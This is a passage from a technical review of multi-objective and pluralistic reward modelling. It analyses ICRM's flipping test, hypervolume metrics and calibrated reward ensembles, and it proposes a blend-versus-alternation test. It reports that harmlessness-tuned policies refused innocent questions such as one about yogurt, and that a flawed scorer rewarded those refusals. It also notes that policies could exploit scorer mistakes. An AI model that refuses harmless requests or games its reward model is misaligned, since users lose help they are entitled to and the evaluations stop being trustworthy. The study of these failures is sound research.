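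### Flipping some of the demonstrations

Hong and colleagues tested ICRM, their in-context reward model with a Beta posterior, on pairs of answers to moral dilemmas from a game called princi/pal. The demonstrations came from a different dataset, SafeRLHF. In a share ρ of them, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They raised ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and recorded p̂(ρ), the share of held-out dilemma pairs on which the model followed the flipped preference. The error is the average gap between the two:

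$$E=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{\rho}\big|\hat p(\rho)-\rho\big|$$

ICRM's error was 0.099 with 8 demonstrations and 0.076 with 64. An ordinary Qwen3-4B model, prompted to act as a judge, had a larger error at every number of demonstrations tested. ICRM also followed the flip more often each time ρ rose. It achieved these results even though it was trained on the assumption that each dataset follows one consistent preference, and with at most 16 demonstrations at a time.

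The reported errors are probably a little too low, because Hong and colleagues used this same error to choose the best combination of two base models and several values of λ (Qwen3-4B with λ = 0.1). Every version they compared still beat the prompted judge. The improvement from 8 to 64 demonstrations may also be partly an artefact, because it is impossible to flip exactly 10% of eight examples. If they rounded to the nearest whole example, a model that matched the flipped share exactly would have an error of 0.027 at N = 8 and 0.003 at N = 64 (own arithmetic). That difference is about as large as the reported improvement.

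### Why a perfect blend would score badly

Suppose 30% of the demonstrations are flipped because 30% of the judges hold the opposite preference. A reward model that captured this blend would give the usual winner a preference probability of 0.7 on every pair. But the test counts only which answer gets the higher score, and the usual winner would still score higher every time. The model would therefore follow the flip on 0% of pairs, for a gap of 0.3.

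This model switches sides on all pairs at once when ρ passes 0.5. Its gaps rise from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1 when ρ is below 0.5, and fall through the same five values when ρ is above 0.5, so these ten gaps add up to 2. At ρ = 0.5 every pair is a tie, and the gap is between 0 and 0.5 depending on how the ties break. The error is the mean of these 11 gaps, which is between 2/11 and 2.5/11. The table compares this model with three others (own arithmetic).

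| Hypothetical model | Error |
|---|---|
| μ equals the mixture on every pair | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| The same, plus a random error in each pair's μ (standard deviation 0.3) | 0.03 |
| Certain on every pair, and follows the flip on a share ρ of them | 0 |
| Ignores the demonstrations and guesses | 0.27 |

A model that never outputs a blended probability gets the best score. Making the blending model less accurate improves its score, because random errors make some pairs cross the threshold early and others late.

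ICRM's error of 0.076 is well below 0.18, so its μ can't equal the mixture on every pair. It must switch sides at different values of ρ on different pairs. This could be reasonable, since overturning an obvious choice should take more flipped examples than overturning a close one. But random variation would look the same in this test.

A better measure would take the distance between μ and the mixture for each pair and average these distances. This would need no new data, because ICRM already outputs μ for every pair. However, flipping labels would still produce an odd blend, because a reversed safety label represents a preference for the more harmful answer, whereas the conflict developers face is between safety and some other quality people want.

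### What the penalty contributes

Hong and colleagues also trained versions of ICRM with parts removed and ran the flipping test on PKU-SafeRLHF. The in-context Bradley–Terry model uses the same demonstrations but the ordinary loss. The other three versions use a Beta posterior. One has no KL penalty towards the flat prior, one has a fixed penalty, and one has the full method's penalty, which weakens as demonstrations are added. The table gives their errors.

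| Version | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context Bradley–Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Beta posterior, no penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beta posterior, fixed penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta posterior, weakening penalty | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Without the penalty, the Beta form does no better than the Bradley–Terry model, so it explains none of the gain on its own. Both have errors close to the 0.27 of a model that guesses. That doesn't prove that they ignored the demonstrations, because a model that switched every pair at once, but only when ρ passed 0.6, would have an error of 0.25 (own arithmetic).

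It is less obvious why the penalty helps. The test depends only on which of two utilities is higher, so pulling every μ towards one half by the same proportion would not change the order of any pair or the error. The penalty must therefore have changed how the network uses the demonstrations, but the ablation doesn't show how.

The ablation also lacks a natural control, which would be a Bradley–Terry model with comparable regularization. With a fixed penalty of λ = 0.1, the best posterior for a pair with a consistent winner has a mean of 0.917. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels of 0.917 instead of 1 has the same optimum (own derivation). If that model also scored about 0.14, developers could get the benefit without a Beta distribution. Repeated training runs would help, since the ablation gives only one number per version.

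### Two kinds of prompt

For their second test, Hong and colleagues used two parts of the RM-Bench safety data. The model should prefer a real answer to the benign prompts in one part and a refusal of the adversarial prompts in the other. They mixed demonstrations from the two parts so that 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% favoured a response, then plotted accuracy on one part against accuracy on the other.

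More response-oriented demonstrations raised accuracy on the benign prompts and lowered it on the adversarial ones. The Llama-3.2-3B version covered a wide range of trade-offs, and the Qwen3-4B version reached high accuracy on both kinds of prompt at once. Hong and colleagues conclude that μ reflects the mixture instead of collapsing to one objective.

These objectives need not conflict, though. The prompts are different, so a reward model can correctly score an answer higher for the benign question and a refusal higher for the dangerous one. The Llama version's wider range consists of mistakes, such as scoring a refusal above an answer for a harmless question after training on too many refusals. A model that made no mistakes would have a single point at (1, 1), with no trade-off.

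### Computing a hypervolume

The usual summary of such a plot is its hypervolume. Measured from the origin, the point (0.9, 0.5) covers a rectangle with an area of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the point (0.7, 0.8) covers 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The rectangles overlap in an area of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so together they cover 0.45 + 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.66. A single point at (0.82, 0.82) covers 0.67 (own arithmetic), so it scores higher than the pair although it offers the user no choice.

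This seems to happen on RM-Bench. With 32 demonstrations, the full ICRM has a hypervolume of 0.99, and the in-context Bradley–Terry model has 0.93. If every mixture had an accuracy below m on at least one of the two parts, the hypervolume could be at most 1 − (1 − m)². A value of 0.99 therefore means at least one mixture was about 90% accurate on both parts (own derivation).

An ordinary reward model does nearly as well without any demonstrations to steer it. In the same paper, a released 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model gets 96.0% on RM-Bench's safety data. If this figure weights the two parts of the data equally, the model's one fixed point has a hypervolume of about 0.92 (own arithmetic). The rise in ICRM's hypervolume with more demonstrations shows that it gets better at the task, but is little evidence of whether it can represent a range of trade-offs.

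Hypervolume also depends on the reference point, which can determine whether the extremes or the compromise scores higher. In the running example, one system might offer only the extremes A and C, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another only the compromise B, at (0.4, 0.4). With the reference point at the origin, A and C cover no area and B covers 0.16. With it at (−0.5, −0.5), A and C together cover 1.25 and B covers 0.81 (own arithmetic). Lee and colleagues set the reference point just below the lowest score any compared method reached on each objective, so adding one bad method can move it and change every other method's result.

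The number of points also affects the area covered. Five evenly spaced points on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) cover an area of 0.375, and eleven cover 0.45 (own arithmetic). Gu and colleagues evaluated MORLHF and MODPO at five weight vectors, because these methods take more compute, and the other methods at eleven. This puts MORLHF and MODPO at a disadvantage, but the 20% gain from using eleven points instead of five is too small to explain ParetoHqD's 48% lead over MODPO (own arithmetic).

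### Pairs that force a choice

A stricter test uses pairs on which the helpfulness and safety labels disagree. As with A and C, a model that chooses the more helpful answer in such a pair is always wrong about safety. The two accuracies therefore add up to one, so no mixture of demonstrations can dominate another, and a single strong result can't substitute for a range of trade-offs.

The separate labels in PKU-SafeRLHF allow such a selection. In the ablation, the hypervolume on this dataset at N = 32 was 0.40 for the full ICRM, 0.38 with a fixed penalty, 0.35 for the in-context Bradley–Terry model and 0.34 without a penalty. If all the test pairs have opposite labels, five points can cover at most 0.42 (own arithmetic), so ICRM would be close to the ceiling. One would expect values this low if most of the pairs conflict.

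Even here, a true blend scores poorly on the measure. A model whose μ equals the mixture chooses the safe answer on every pair until the mixture passes one half, and the helpful answer on every pair after that. Its points are (0, 1), (1, 0) and, with ties broken evenly, (0.5, 0.5). They cover 0.25, the same as a model that guesses (own arithmetic). As in the flipping test, a model scores well only if it chooses the safe answer on some pairs and the helpful answer on others.

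### Do the outputs follow the requested weights?

Hypervolume does not depend on which request produced which point. A policy that refused when users asked for helpfulness and gave full details when they asked for harmlessness would have the same hypervolume as one that did the reverse. Lee and colleagues therefore report three other numbers over their eleven weight vectors: the worst weighted score (given in the comparison of methods above), the average weighted score, which they call the inner product, and the gap between the best and worst scores.

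On the running example, a policy that always picks the best answer for the requested weights has an average weighted score of 0.77. One that does the opposite gets 0.23, and one that ignores the weights and flips a coin between A and C gets 0.50. The average therefore detects reversed control, but it doesn't separate control from answer quality. A policy that ignored the weights and always gave an answer at (0.8, 0.8) would get 0.80, more than the policy that followed the weights but could choose only from A, B and C (own arithmetic).

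The gap is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues treat a small gap as good because the policy then scores similarly under all weights. In the running example, the obedient policy has a gap of 0.5 and the coin-flipping policy has a gap of 0 (own arithmetic). They warn about this difficulty and advise reading the gap together with the worst score and the front.

On the BeaverTails prompts, with harmlessness and helpfulness as objectives, the proposed method, MAESTRO, had the highest average weighted score (1.32), followed by Bone Soups (1.12), Rewarded Soups (0.98), RiC (0.83) and Panacea (0.77). MAESTRO also had the smallest gap, 1.16, compared with about 2 for Bone Soups and Rewarded Soups. On summarisation, the ranking depended on the measure. Panacea had the highest average weighted score of the five methods, but also the lowest hypervolume, the lowest worst score and the largest gap.

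A transfer test gives the most direct evidence of control. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prompt, so that it asked for humour and helpfulness in stated proportions. They also ran the reverse test. The policies traced most of a Pareto front for objectives they had not been trained to trade off. The starting model barely changed its answers when given the same prompts, and the trained policies covered a range four to five times as wide as it did. This suggests that the policies learned something general about reading percentages in a prompt.

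The objectives or reward models, rather than the method, can cause a lack of response to the weights. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, where the objectives hardly conflict, many weight settings gave results that another setting beat on both objectives. With the replacement reward model that left MAESTRO's answers nearly the same for all weights, even the separate MORLHF policies spread out only slightly. Any test of control should begin by checking how often the reward models for the two objectives rank answers in the same order.

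It is also unclear what following the weights should mean. A user who asks for 51% helpfulness probably expects something in between, but a policy that responds with A has maximised the weighted sum it was trained on. Gu and colleagues' direction rule defines a target ray for each weight vector, so one could measure each answer's distance from its ray, but they report average rewards, hypervolume and the rate of degenerate text instead.

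### Who does the scoring?

Gu and colleagues used the same two GPT-2 reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, to select the training answers and to score the final responses to 2,000 test prompts. A policy could therefore score well by learning to produce answers that these models score highly, including those they score highly by mistake.

Scores from such models can also miss degenerate text. In one test conversation, a user announced a plan to extort money from a company's chief executive, and the MORLHF policy replied with "What?" over and over. A harmlessness score alone would be a poor way to catch this reply, because it isn't harmful.

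Lee and colleagues trained against the same two GPT-2 scorers. When they rescored the responses with new reward models, they found a fault in the training scorer for harmlessness. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, policies set to strongly favor harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer gave these refusals a positive score, but the new scorer gave them a negative one. As a result, the harmless half of every method's front got worse on both objectives.

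The same fault could affect Gu and colleagues' main results, because they used the same prompts. Some of the apparent trade-off there may come from a scorer rewarding pointless refusals. Lee and colleagues consider their BeaverTails results cleaner, since most of those prompts are harmful and a refusal is usually appropriate. However, a new scorer is still a model with its own faults, and it still gives each answer one number per objective. None of these scores measures how a group of people would divide over the answer.

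### Comparing a model with people's votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a criterion based on such divisions. They replace the single reward model with an ensemble, a small set of reward functions r_j with shares c_j that add up to one. Each function votes for the answer to which it gives the higher score, so the ensemble predicts that a share

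$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_j c_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

of people prefer the first answer. Write p* for the true share. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within ε if

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p-p^{*})^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where the average is over prompts and pairs of answers. Because it takes the error on each pair before averaging, this criterion catches models that are right about a group of pairs only on average.

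In the running example, an ensemble with a helpfulness function (60%) and a harmlessness function (40%) is perfectly calibrated, since it reproduces the 60/40 split on every pair.

A small ensemble is enough for a good approximation. If k people are drawn at random and their reward functions are weighted equally, the expected squared error for any pair is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one such group must do as well as the average, so 25 functions are enough for ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points (own derivation). Halpern and colleagues prove a result of this form, in which the number of functions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with a finite list of answers and known vote shares. In practice, they train each new reward function on the remaining errors and then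 add it to the ensemble.

They worry that an ensemble might need extreme members to match the votes, but prove that the error stays bounded when outliers are removed. An outlier is a function whose rate of disagreement with randomly chosen annotators is more than m times the best possible function's rate plus (m + 1)√ε, where m is at least 2. After the outliers are removed, the error is at most (√ε + 1/(m − 1))². This guarantee is weak for divided populations. With m = 2, the bound is above 1. With m = 3 or more, no function in the running example can be an outlier, because the best function already disagrees with 40% of judgments and three times that would exceed 100% (own arithmetic).

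Halpern and colleagues report that their trained ensembles have a lower squared error than the best possible single reward function that predicts only vote shares of 0% or 100%. This baseline is easy to beat if the aim is to predict vote shares. In the running example, such a function has an error of 0.16, because it predicts 100% where the truth is 60%. The fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts 57% and 63%, so its error is only 0.001 (own arithmetic). The comparison is fairer if the aim is to train policies, since a policy trained without a penalty depends only on the order of the scores.

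If n people vote on a pair, sampling error in their votes inflates the measured squared error by p*(1 − p*)/n on average. With four voters and p* = 0.5, even a perfect model would have an average measured error of 0.0625. Halpern and colleagues note that the measured error is biased. The bias is the same for every model tested on the same pairs, so it does not affect their ranking, and one can remove it by subtracting v(1 − v)/(n − 1) for each pair, where v is the observed share (own derivation). Fang and colleagues trained on datasets with several votes per pair, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer3, which would allow this test if one keeps the evenly split pairs that they discarded.

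Passing the test doesn't show that a model has found the right blend. As Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares, and they aim only to find one that fits. Consider an ensemble in which a third of the functions rank A over B over C, and two fifteenths follow each of the other five possible orders. Like the two-function ensemble, it reproduces every 60/40 split, so both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a product picks one function at random for each request and gives the answer that function ranks highest, which is one of the uses Halpern and colleagues suggest. Users would never see B with the two-function ensemble, but would see it 27% of the time with the six-function ensemble (own arithmetic).

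### A test that separates a blend from alternation

No test described so far distinguishes a model that balances two objectives within one judgment from one that alternates between them. We propose the following design, which would do so for both reward models and policies. All the numbers in it are our own calculations.

Testing a reward model requires a compromise answer that is good enough to win, so B's scores are raised from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6). The test uses two groups of judges. In the first, half the judges consider only helpfulness and half only harmlessness. In the second, every judge gives the two objectives equal weight. Both groups split evenly between A and C, but they differ when comparing B with A. In the first group, only the harmlessness judges prefer B, so it wins half the time. In the second, B is worth 0.6 to every judge and A only 0.5, so B should nearly always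 win.

The researcher then shows demonstrations from one of the two groups, taken from different prompts, to the reward model and records μ for B against A. If the model has captured the difference, μ should be near one half after demonstrations from the first group and near one after demonstrations from the second, while μ for A against C should stay near one half both times. Ten new judges per pair are enough to check that the groups behave as intended, because an evenly divided group would give B nine or more votes out of ten only about 1% of the time.

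Within the first group, the researcher can also change the proportions, say to 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness, and look at μ for A against C on many prompts. A model that blends gives values near 0.6 on every pair. A model that alternates across pairs gives values near 1 on 60% of them and near 0 on the rest. Both average 0.6, but the average distance from 0.6 is about zero for the blending model and about 0.48 for the alternating model. The gap in Hong and colleagues' test would instead be larger for the blending model, at 0.4, compared with zero for the alternating model.

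To test a policy, the researcher asks it to weight the two objectives equally, samples many answers to each prompt, and grades every answer separately on each objective. The table shows three policies that would all appear at the same point on a Pareto front.

| Policy | Average scores | Variance of helpfulness within a prompt | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a compromise at (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
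| Helps fully or refuses at random | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Helps fully on half the prompts, refuses the rest | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |

If a policy chooses at random between two kinds of answer, there is a 6% chance that five answers to the same prompt will all be of one kind. With ten answers, the chance is 0.2%.

Experiments should use prompts on which the objectives conflict, and people, or at least reward models that had no part in the training, should grade the answers. Experiments should count degenerate answers separately, since a string of repeated words may well get a middling score on both objectives. Someone should also write a compromise answer for each prompt, and the graders should confirm that it does reasonably well on both objectives. Some prompts may not have such an answer, and a policy that alternates between the objectives on those prompts has not failed.
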